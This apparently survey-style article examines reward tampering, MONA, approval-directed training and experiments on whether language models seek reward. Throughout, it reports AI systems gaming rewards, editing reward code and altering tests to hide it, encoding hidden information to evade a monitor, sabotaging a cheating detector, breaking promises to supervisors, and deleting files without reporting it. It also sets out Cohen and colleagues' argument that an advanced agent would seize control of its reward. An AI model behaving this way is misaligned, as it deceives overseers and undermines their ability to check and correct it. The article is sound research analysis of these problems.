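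| Agent's training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate query | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, delivered without blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had no reason to tamper, so its 6% tampering rate roughly indicates how often agents disturb the blocks by accident. The approval agents in the table learned by policy gradients. With Q-learning, separate queries cut tampering from 26% to 12%.

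Most of the improvement came from judging one action at a time. Agents that learned from approval of their own actions did not seek out blocks, but they tampered with any on their way to the apples. Separate queries removed much of this tampering.

The detector had worked well on an agent that had not trained against it, ending 98% of that agent's episodes. The agent that trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

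The approval in these tests came from a network that had learned the task from true rewards, so the experiment shows how agents respond when the judge is good but the channel carrying its approval can be corrupted. A human judge would also make mistakes.

### MONA

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, addresses plans in which one step sets up a reward at a later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose the following training procedure:

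1. The designers divide the task into steps small enough for an overseer to assess.
2. The agent takes an action.
3. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing its actual results. This prediction is the approval, r^A.
4. Training makes the action more or less likely according to r^I + r^A, where r^I is any immediate reward from the task. Rewards from later steps have no effect on it.

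The agent can still carry out long plans, but the overseer has to supply the foresight. Suppose the summariser first writes a checklist for grading its summary and then writes the summary. The overseer gives a thorough checklist 0.8 and a trivial one 0.5. The summary then scores 0.6 on the thorough checklist and 1 on the trivial one. With γ = 0.9, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial checklist, because its discounted total is 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, while the thorough checklist's is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.34. MONA favours the thorough checklist because it scores each checklist only by the overseer's rating.

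In terms of the causal influence diagrams described earlier, a MONA agent has an incentive to control the present state and present rewards, but nothing after that.

### Three tests and a reproduction

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards.

In the first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told it at the start that it was a bad programmer. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same expected output, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it received less of the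 measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. In the invented data, the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that rarely triggered the monitor but scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing the stated nationality greatly reduced this model's score but had no effect on the MONA model, which scored about as well as is possible without that information.

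The monitor probably did not cause the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still encoded it the same way.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score with both boxes. Agents that planned only one step ahead, guided by good approval, pushed in one box, while those that planned further ahead learned to block the camera.

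Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, repackaged the code for this environment and checked the published data for agents controlled by neural networks. Ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. The check confirms the original numbers but did not include an independent training run.

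Heath also trained agents on approval from a learned model, which is closer to what a developer would have in practice. The best of these agents never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that has barely learned to push boxes probably hasn't learned to block cameras either. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

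### What the approval may depend on

MONA's protection against reward hacking depends on keeping actual results out of the approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues rated each rewritten application by giving it to a frozen model and scoring that model's decision. Reward hacking returned because the agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of its text, which led the frozen model to use nationality in its decisions, though no one had intended this.

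Their safest option is for the overseer to approve an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task without the agent. This rules out any plan that the overseer couldn't carry out. A less restrictive option, which they expect to be the right choice most often, is to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues the work. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders who spotted the hidden nationality would forecast a high score, and the overseer would approve the trick without understanding it. The least restrictive option is to wait for the real outcome and rate each action by it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

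MONA's safety reduces its performance, although the loss need not be large. If the approval gives the exact value of continuing in the best possible way, MONA finds the best policy. If it gives the value of continuing as a certain expert would, MONA does at least as well as the expert. But it would probably never find a move like the 37th that the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They do not recommend it for current systems, in which they think people can still detect and correct reward hacking.

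MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit in a single step. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Smaller steps leave less room for such tricks but require the overseer to do more of the planning.

### Outputs that fool the judge

Suppose the summariser can invent precise figures that its overseer has no time to check. The overseer rates the summary with invented figures at 0.8, although its true quality is 0.2, and rates an honest one at 0.6. An approval-directed agent would therefore invent the figures. Short-sightedness and separate queries would not help, because the overseer's sincere judgement is wrong. *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* describes a milder form of the problem, in which many strategies look equally good to the overseer and the agent has no reason to avoid the bad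 ones. Farquhar and colleagues add that asking an agent to explain its action before the overseer rates it can make this kind of deception more likely.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objects to having agents optimise someone's evaluation of their plans. Such an agent gains from every error its judge can make, so the harder it searches, the more reliable the judge has to be. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner proposes instead an agent with its own values, which guide its search for plans but are not what it tries to maximise. For example, an agent that values learning avoids situations that would trick it into feeling that it had learned something, because it would then learn less.

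This moves part of the difficulty to training, where somebody has to instil the values, usually by judging the agent's behaviour. If an overseer rewards summaries with invented figures, the agent may come to value impressive figures for their own sake and keep looking for better ways to produce them. Turner's point still applies to an agent whose values are roughly right, since it has no reason to seek out the cases where they go wrong. But an imperfect judge is also good enough if it isn't fooled by any output that this particular agent can find.

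Christiano had already considered this problem in *Approval directed agents*, noting that Hugh might rate actions highly without understanding them. His solution is to apply approval to the agent's internal decisions as well. Arthur would look for flaws in Hugh's ratings only if Hugh would approve of that search, which he presumably wouldn't. Approval can't govern every level, since predicting Hugh's approval itself takes computation, and the lowest-level operations just follow the program. Christiano considers it an open question whether anyone can build a capable agent like this without goal-directed parts.

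### Changing the judge

A goal that refers to a person's judgement can also go wrong if the agent changes the person. Abram Demski discusses this problem in *Stable Pointers to Value*. Current-utility evaluation removes an agent's reason to edit a utility function stored in its own code. But if the function is "whatever Hugh approves of", it points to a person the agent can influence. A stable pointer would keep referring to what Hugh values, no matter what the agent did to him.

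Uesato and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is. It might learn to turn the user into someone who gives high ratings or has simple wishes. An approval-directed assistant has no reason to plan this to raise later ratings. Separate queries help further if the influence raises all ratings equally. If flattery adds 0.2 to every rating, honest work still rates higher than faking. But if the assistant persuades its user that flattery is a service, the user will approve of flattery when asked about it, and training will reinforce it. With written outputs, the separation may also fail during judgement, because the overseer has to read the proposed text, which may be persuasive.

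Indirect normativity gives the agent a more stable goal, such as what Hugh would have concluded after reflecting from his state of mind last Monday. Nothing the agent does today can change that conclusion. But the agent has to work out the result of reflection that never took place, and it has no reason to care if the real Hugh later changes his mind for good reasons. This second problem is the same as the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe.

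Christiano wants the agent, Arthur, to help its overseer, Hugh, become wiser, so Hugh's judgement will change over time. In an approval-directed system, he writes, "the overseer is not stable, but the overseer's values are". But Arthur can change Hugh's ratings either by pointing out a real mistake or by talking him out of a correct opinion. If Hugh would approve of both conversations beforehand, approval alone gives Arthur no reason to prefer the honest one.

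## Whether trained models pursue their reward

In the formal results so far, a designer specifies the agent's goal, such as the total of its future rewards or an overseer's rating. Developers don't specify a language model's goal this way. They train the model with a reward and then have to find out what goal, if any, it has learned. A summariser trained on its measured score might pursue good summaries or high scores, or it might just repeat whatever scored well before. The results on tampering apply directly only if it pursues high scores.

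### The case that an advanced agent would take over its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent that plans to maximise its reward would interfere with whatever delivers it. They imagine a box that displays how good the state of the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The box is always right, so the designers already have a way to measure what they want.

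The agent has to learn what its reward depends on, and two hypotheses fit all its experience. Either the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera sees. These come apart only if something gets between the two, such as a sheet of paper with a 1 written on it. The rest of the argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a person does, so it thinks of both.
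2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands what it could gain by finding out which one is true.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers had in mind.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs little, whichever is true.
5. If no theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably do it. This includes taking lasting control of its own reward.
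6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat weaker ones in any contest it is possible to win, so people who tried to stop it would probably fail.

The agent's reward is whatever number the camera records, so the test can only show that holding up the paper brings a reward of 1. After that, the agent does best by keeping control of the camera and protecting it from every possible interruption. More energy and material would always make the camera slightly safer, but people need those resources too. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the outcome would probably be catastrophic.

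The summariser may test faking even if it thinks it unlikely that only the delivered number matters. Let q be the probability it gives to that hypothesis. If it fakes once and the hypothesis is true, it can go on faking for a total reward of 10. If the hypothesis is false, it loses one step's reward and returns to work, for a total of 5.4. Working throughout yields 6, so it runs the test when 10q + 5.4(1 − q) is more than 6, or when q is above 13%. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the threshold falls to 1.5%.

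The fourth assumption matters a great deal for weaker agents. If the designer always caught the test and switched the summariser off afterwards, testing would be worth at most 1, and the summariser would keep summarising instead. Cohen and colleagues expect an advanced agent to find a test that nobody notices or minds. This expectation is plausible for an agent much more capable than its supervisors, but less so for one they can watch closely.

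The conclusion resembles the one about the delusion box, except that this agent discovers for itself that the signal can stop matching what it is meant to measure. Both arguments assume an agent that plans to get as much reward as possible, and neither shows that training would produce one.

### Reward as something that shapes a model

Alex Turner disputes that starting point in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In policy-gradient training, which Uesato and colleagues used for approval, the reward determines only how strongly an update reinforces whatever computation led to the action. The model doesn't have to receive the reward as an input, represent it or pursue it. Turner compares reward to a chisel that shapes the model.

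If the summariser reads a document carefully, writes a good summary and gets an above-average reward, the update strengthens careful reading. After many such updates, the summariser may care about accuracy, or it may read carefully out of habit. Training strengthens a desire for reward only if thinking about reward helped to produce the actions that earned it. Training also can't reinforce faking until the summariser has faked. If it fakes once in a million summaries and trains on 100,000, there is about a 10% chance that it ever fakes during training. The agent in Cohen's argument can work out in advance how much reward faking would earn, so it doesn't have to fake by chance first.

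Turner adds that a capable agent with other values would have a reason to avoid an easy source of reward, since the reward would train it to want more. People avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason.

Turner's argument shows that a model needn't end up pursuing its reward, though it still might. Language models are more likely to do so than agents that start with no knowledge, because they have read about graders, tests and reinforcement learning and don't have to discover the idea of pursuing reward by accident. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that working out what the grader rewards scores well in almost any training environment. Each time this reasoning raises the model's score, training strengthens it through the mechanism Turner describes.

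An analysis of incentives also can't settle whether trained models pursue their reward. A causal influence diagram can show what an agent would gain by tampering, but the analyst must first specify the utility the agent maximises, and for a trained model that utility is unknown.

### What would tell the possibilities apart

In ordinary training, a summariser whose goal is good summaries, one whose goal is high scores and one that acts out of habit can all behave the same way. Their behaviour should differ when circumstances change.

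| Change | Wants good summaries | Wants high scores | Runs on habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns that the grader now gives full marks to fakes | Keeps working | Fakes | Keeps working until further training changes it |
| It gains access to the grading program | Leaves it alone | Edits it if that looks safe | Edits it only if something similar paid off before |
| It learns that nobody will grade the summary | Keeps working | Has no particular reason to work | Keeps working |

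Whether a model cheats is not enough to determine whether it seeks high scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of Højmark and colleagues' study, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests as ones to skip. The model could have learned to do this without ever thinking about its reward. Conversely, a model that constantly thinks about its reward might never cheat if it expects the grader to penalise cheating.

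Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, an automated scorer in a test, or a monitor after release. The most informative evidence about reward-seeking would come from changing only what a model believes about the grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Reward-seeking can vary with the setting, so in conversation a model might rely on its sense of what users like, but think about graders when it writes code.

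### Models that edited their reward code

Early experiments tested only whether a language model would tamper with its reward at all. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious forms of gaming. In the first tasks, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, and in later ones by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The researchers then gave it a task it had not trained on, in which it could edit a copy of the code that computed its own reward.

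| | Trials | Edited the reward code | Also altered the tests to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the series of tasks | 32,768 | 45 | 7 |
| Trained only to be helpful | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |

The model edited the code in about 0.14% of trials. Training it to stop flattering users made this rarer but didn't eliminate it.

The difference between the models shows that gaming can spread from mild cases to a serious one that nobody rewarded, but not that the model wanted reward. A habit of editing whatever file records success would explain altering both a checklist and a reward function. A model that wanted reward and understood the task should also have edited the code far more often than once in 700 trials, unless it thought the edit was risky. The grade inflation that Africa and Ting found is even weaker evidence about goals, because training directly reinforced the inflated grades.

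### What learning to cheat generalises to

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. They taught a model some ways to cheat on such tasks, by describing them either in prompts or in documents it was trained on, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where they knew those methods would work.

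The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the time its cheating began to succeed in more than 2% of attempts, its behaviour got worse on all six of the researchers' tests of misalignment. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the detector in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts fixed its behaviour in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

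A desire for high scores explains only some of this. It could give the model a reason to sabotage a detector that might catch it cheating, but no obvious reason to help a malicious stranger. When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tasks was acceptable, it still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The rewards and the tricks were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what cheating meant in context. A model that learns to cheat against instructions may learn that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. This supports Turner's view that the reward alone doesn't determine what a model comes to value.

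The remedy has limits. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that models trained in this way can still generalise badly.

In other experiments, cheating spread to new tasks, but how much it spread depended on the model. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a set of 8,993 tasks whose prompts state how the reward will be calculated. After models learned to exploit tasks where cheating did little harm, they exploited more serious ones much more often than before. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, two open models learned from examples of known exploits and then faced 13 new types. When the prompt asked them to look for exploits, both found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%.

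### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI tried to measure reward-seeking directly. A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether it is seeking reward. In one set of tests, two versions of OpenAI's o3 mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42%. Telling a model in the prompt what the grader wants is also unreliable, because the model may suspect a test. In one such case, GPT-5.5 followed the user's preference over the grader's because it had recognised the setup.

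They therefore changed the models' beliefs through training, in four steps:

1. They chose a pair of alternatives, such as two ways of building a list in the programming language Python: a compact "comprehension" or a longer loop.
2. A language model wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, from an imaginary world where OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. It wrote a matching set with the preferences reversed.
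3. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the copies:

gap = rate(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − rate(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The two preferences must conflict, because a model that learned only that the grader likes comprehensions might assume that users like them too and write them for the users' sake. The documents never describe how AI models behave, because a model might imitate the description.

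For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert each rate to log-odds before subtracting. This corrects for the limited room that an already very common behaviour has to increase. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 95% to 98% is slightly larger than one from 50% to 70%.

To check the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please the user leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

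### What the method found

The researchers mainly studied a training run of o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They compared four checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive stages of training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The model's preference between any two of those other parties changed much less. A general increase in how readily the model absorbs new documents would have affected those comparisons too, so it can't explain the result. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

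The same method worked for honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. For a late checkpoint, the copy that learned that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy broke it 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

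The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made the model honest, even though leadership now supposedly wanted completion. The model had apparently already been acting as though completion was rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The table shows the gap in favour of the grader for each comparison.

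| Model and behaviour | Before the further training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| o3, breaking a promise (early and late checkpoints) | 16 points | 78 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, using comprehensions (original and trained to cheat) | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, using comprehensions (original and trained to cheat) | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, and comprehensions have nothing to do with cheating, so training gpt-oss-120b to cheat seems to have made it give more weight to graders in general. The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 matches Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the training less deeply. As a Chinese model, it may also be less likely to treat OpenAI's leadership as an authority.

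Nobody rewarded the late o3 checkpoint for keeping its promise. It read that the grader values honesty and applied that information to a new situation, which a model that only had habits would not do. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce models that use their beliefs about reward to decide what to do. The result is compatible with Turner's account of how that happens, but it is a reason not to be confident that reward stays outside the model's aims. It also falls well short of what Cohen and colleagues predict, because the model chose the action it expected to score well and the test gave it no chance to take lasting control of its scores.

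### How far to trust the measurement

All the evidence about training over time comes from one run of one family of models, and the tasks were mostly short. The released version of o3 had safety training, so the 87% figure doesn't apply to it. The method also took a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably. If it found no gap in a new model, that could mean the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. Models often failed to recall the documents in more complex tasks, even when they could answer direct questions about them.

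The articles about the grader may also have been more convincing than those about users, which would make every gap too large. That can't explain why the gaps grew between checkpoints, because all the checkpoints were given the same documents. The growth is more trustworthy than the size of any one gap.

More capable models may notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide their real preferences, so examining their internal activity could help. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This links the representation to the model's behaviour, but a model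 can be aware of a grader without wanting to please it.

### Wanting reward for itself or as a means

A model may pursue the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to another goal. Højmark and colleagues call the first kind of reward-seeking terminal and the second instrumental. Their method can't distinguish the two, because both make a model follow its beliefs about the grader.

The instrumental kind follows from the argument for goal preservation. Suppose the summariser's goal is to write the shortest possible summaries, but the grader gives long ones higher scores. If it writes short summaries during training, it achieves its goal once, for a value of 1, and training then removes that goal. If it writes long ones until training ends after n steps and short ones from then on, the value is 10 × 0.9ⁿ. Waiting is better whenever training lasts 21 steps or fewer, and a model that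 discounted future value less would wait longer. While waiting, it would look like a model whose goal was to get high scores.

Instrumental and terminal reward-seekers behave differently once the grader loses its power. An instrumental reward-seeker no longer needs approval and can pursue its other aim. A terminal one still seeks it, so it might look for a new grader or, as Cohen and colleagues expect, try to take over the reward process. If no grader exists, its goal gives it no guidance, and its behaviour is hard to predict.

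How far ahead the model looks matters just as much. A terminal reward-seeker that cares only about its score on the present task has no reason to secure future scores, just as a MONA agent has no reason to set up later rewards. It would cheat if cheating seemed safe, but it would have no reason to take over a data centre unless that raised its present score. Cohen's argument applies only to a model that cares about its reward over a long future. The promise-breaking test doesn't show whether o3 cared about long-term reward, because the promise and the task both ended within one episode.

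### How often current models cheat

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. It includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which has covered 20 models. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, meeting the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

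| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates are all from OpenAI and Anthropic. The differences are large enough to matter when choosing a model for such tasks. A low average can still hide frequent cheating in one scenario, since a model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%.

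A low rate doesn't show why a model is honest. A summariser whose goal is good summaries has no reason to fake, but neither does one whose goal is high scores if it predicts that it would be caught. Developers who penalise cheating in training may produce a model that aims to do honest work, or one that has learned that graders now look for cheating. Both would do well on Gray Swan's test, and their behaviour would differ only where the model predicted that nobody was checking or that the grader preferred a different result.

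Rates also depend heavily on the test. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the UK AI Security Institute found cheating rates between 7.8% and 14.1% for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, over 475 runs of cybersecurity tests each. These models came before those at the top of Gray Swan's list, so the figures don't contradict each other. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites the evaluator METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one test.

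Instructions also affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that the strictest of three prompts cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although stricter wording increased it for four models. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When the instructions defined ability as the model's own thinking, it played five games without the engine and lost. Some apparent cheating may therefore come from a loose reading of the task, although a loose reading is a weaker excuse for not disclosing the engine.

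Other agents can have an even stronger influence. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. This resembles reward-seeking, since an accepted cheat is evidence about what the grader rewards. But most agents also copied cheats labeled "rejected", which a model seeking only a high score should avoid, so imitation probably explains part of the effect.

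A headline quotation in Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, links cheating on minor tasks to worse problems when the stakes are higher. The experiments on how cheating generalises give that some support. Good behaviour in minor tests is much weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, because a model can show the first without the second. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment that severe.

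Combining the two kinds of test would be more informative than either alone. Researchers could take a model that rarely cheats, train one copy to believe that graders reward results at any cost and another to believe that they reward honesty, and test both in Gray Swan's scenarios. If both copies still cheated in about 1% of runs, and the researchers had confirmed that the copies recalled their new beliefs during the tasks, the model's honesty would probably not depend on its beliefs about what graders reward. If the rate rose to 50% in the first copy alone, the original low score would mostly have reflected those beliefs.
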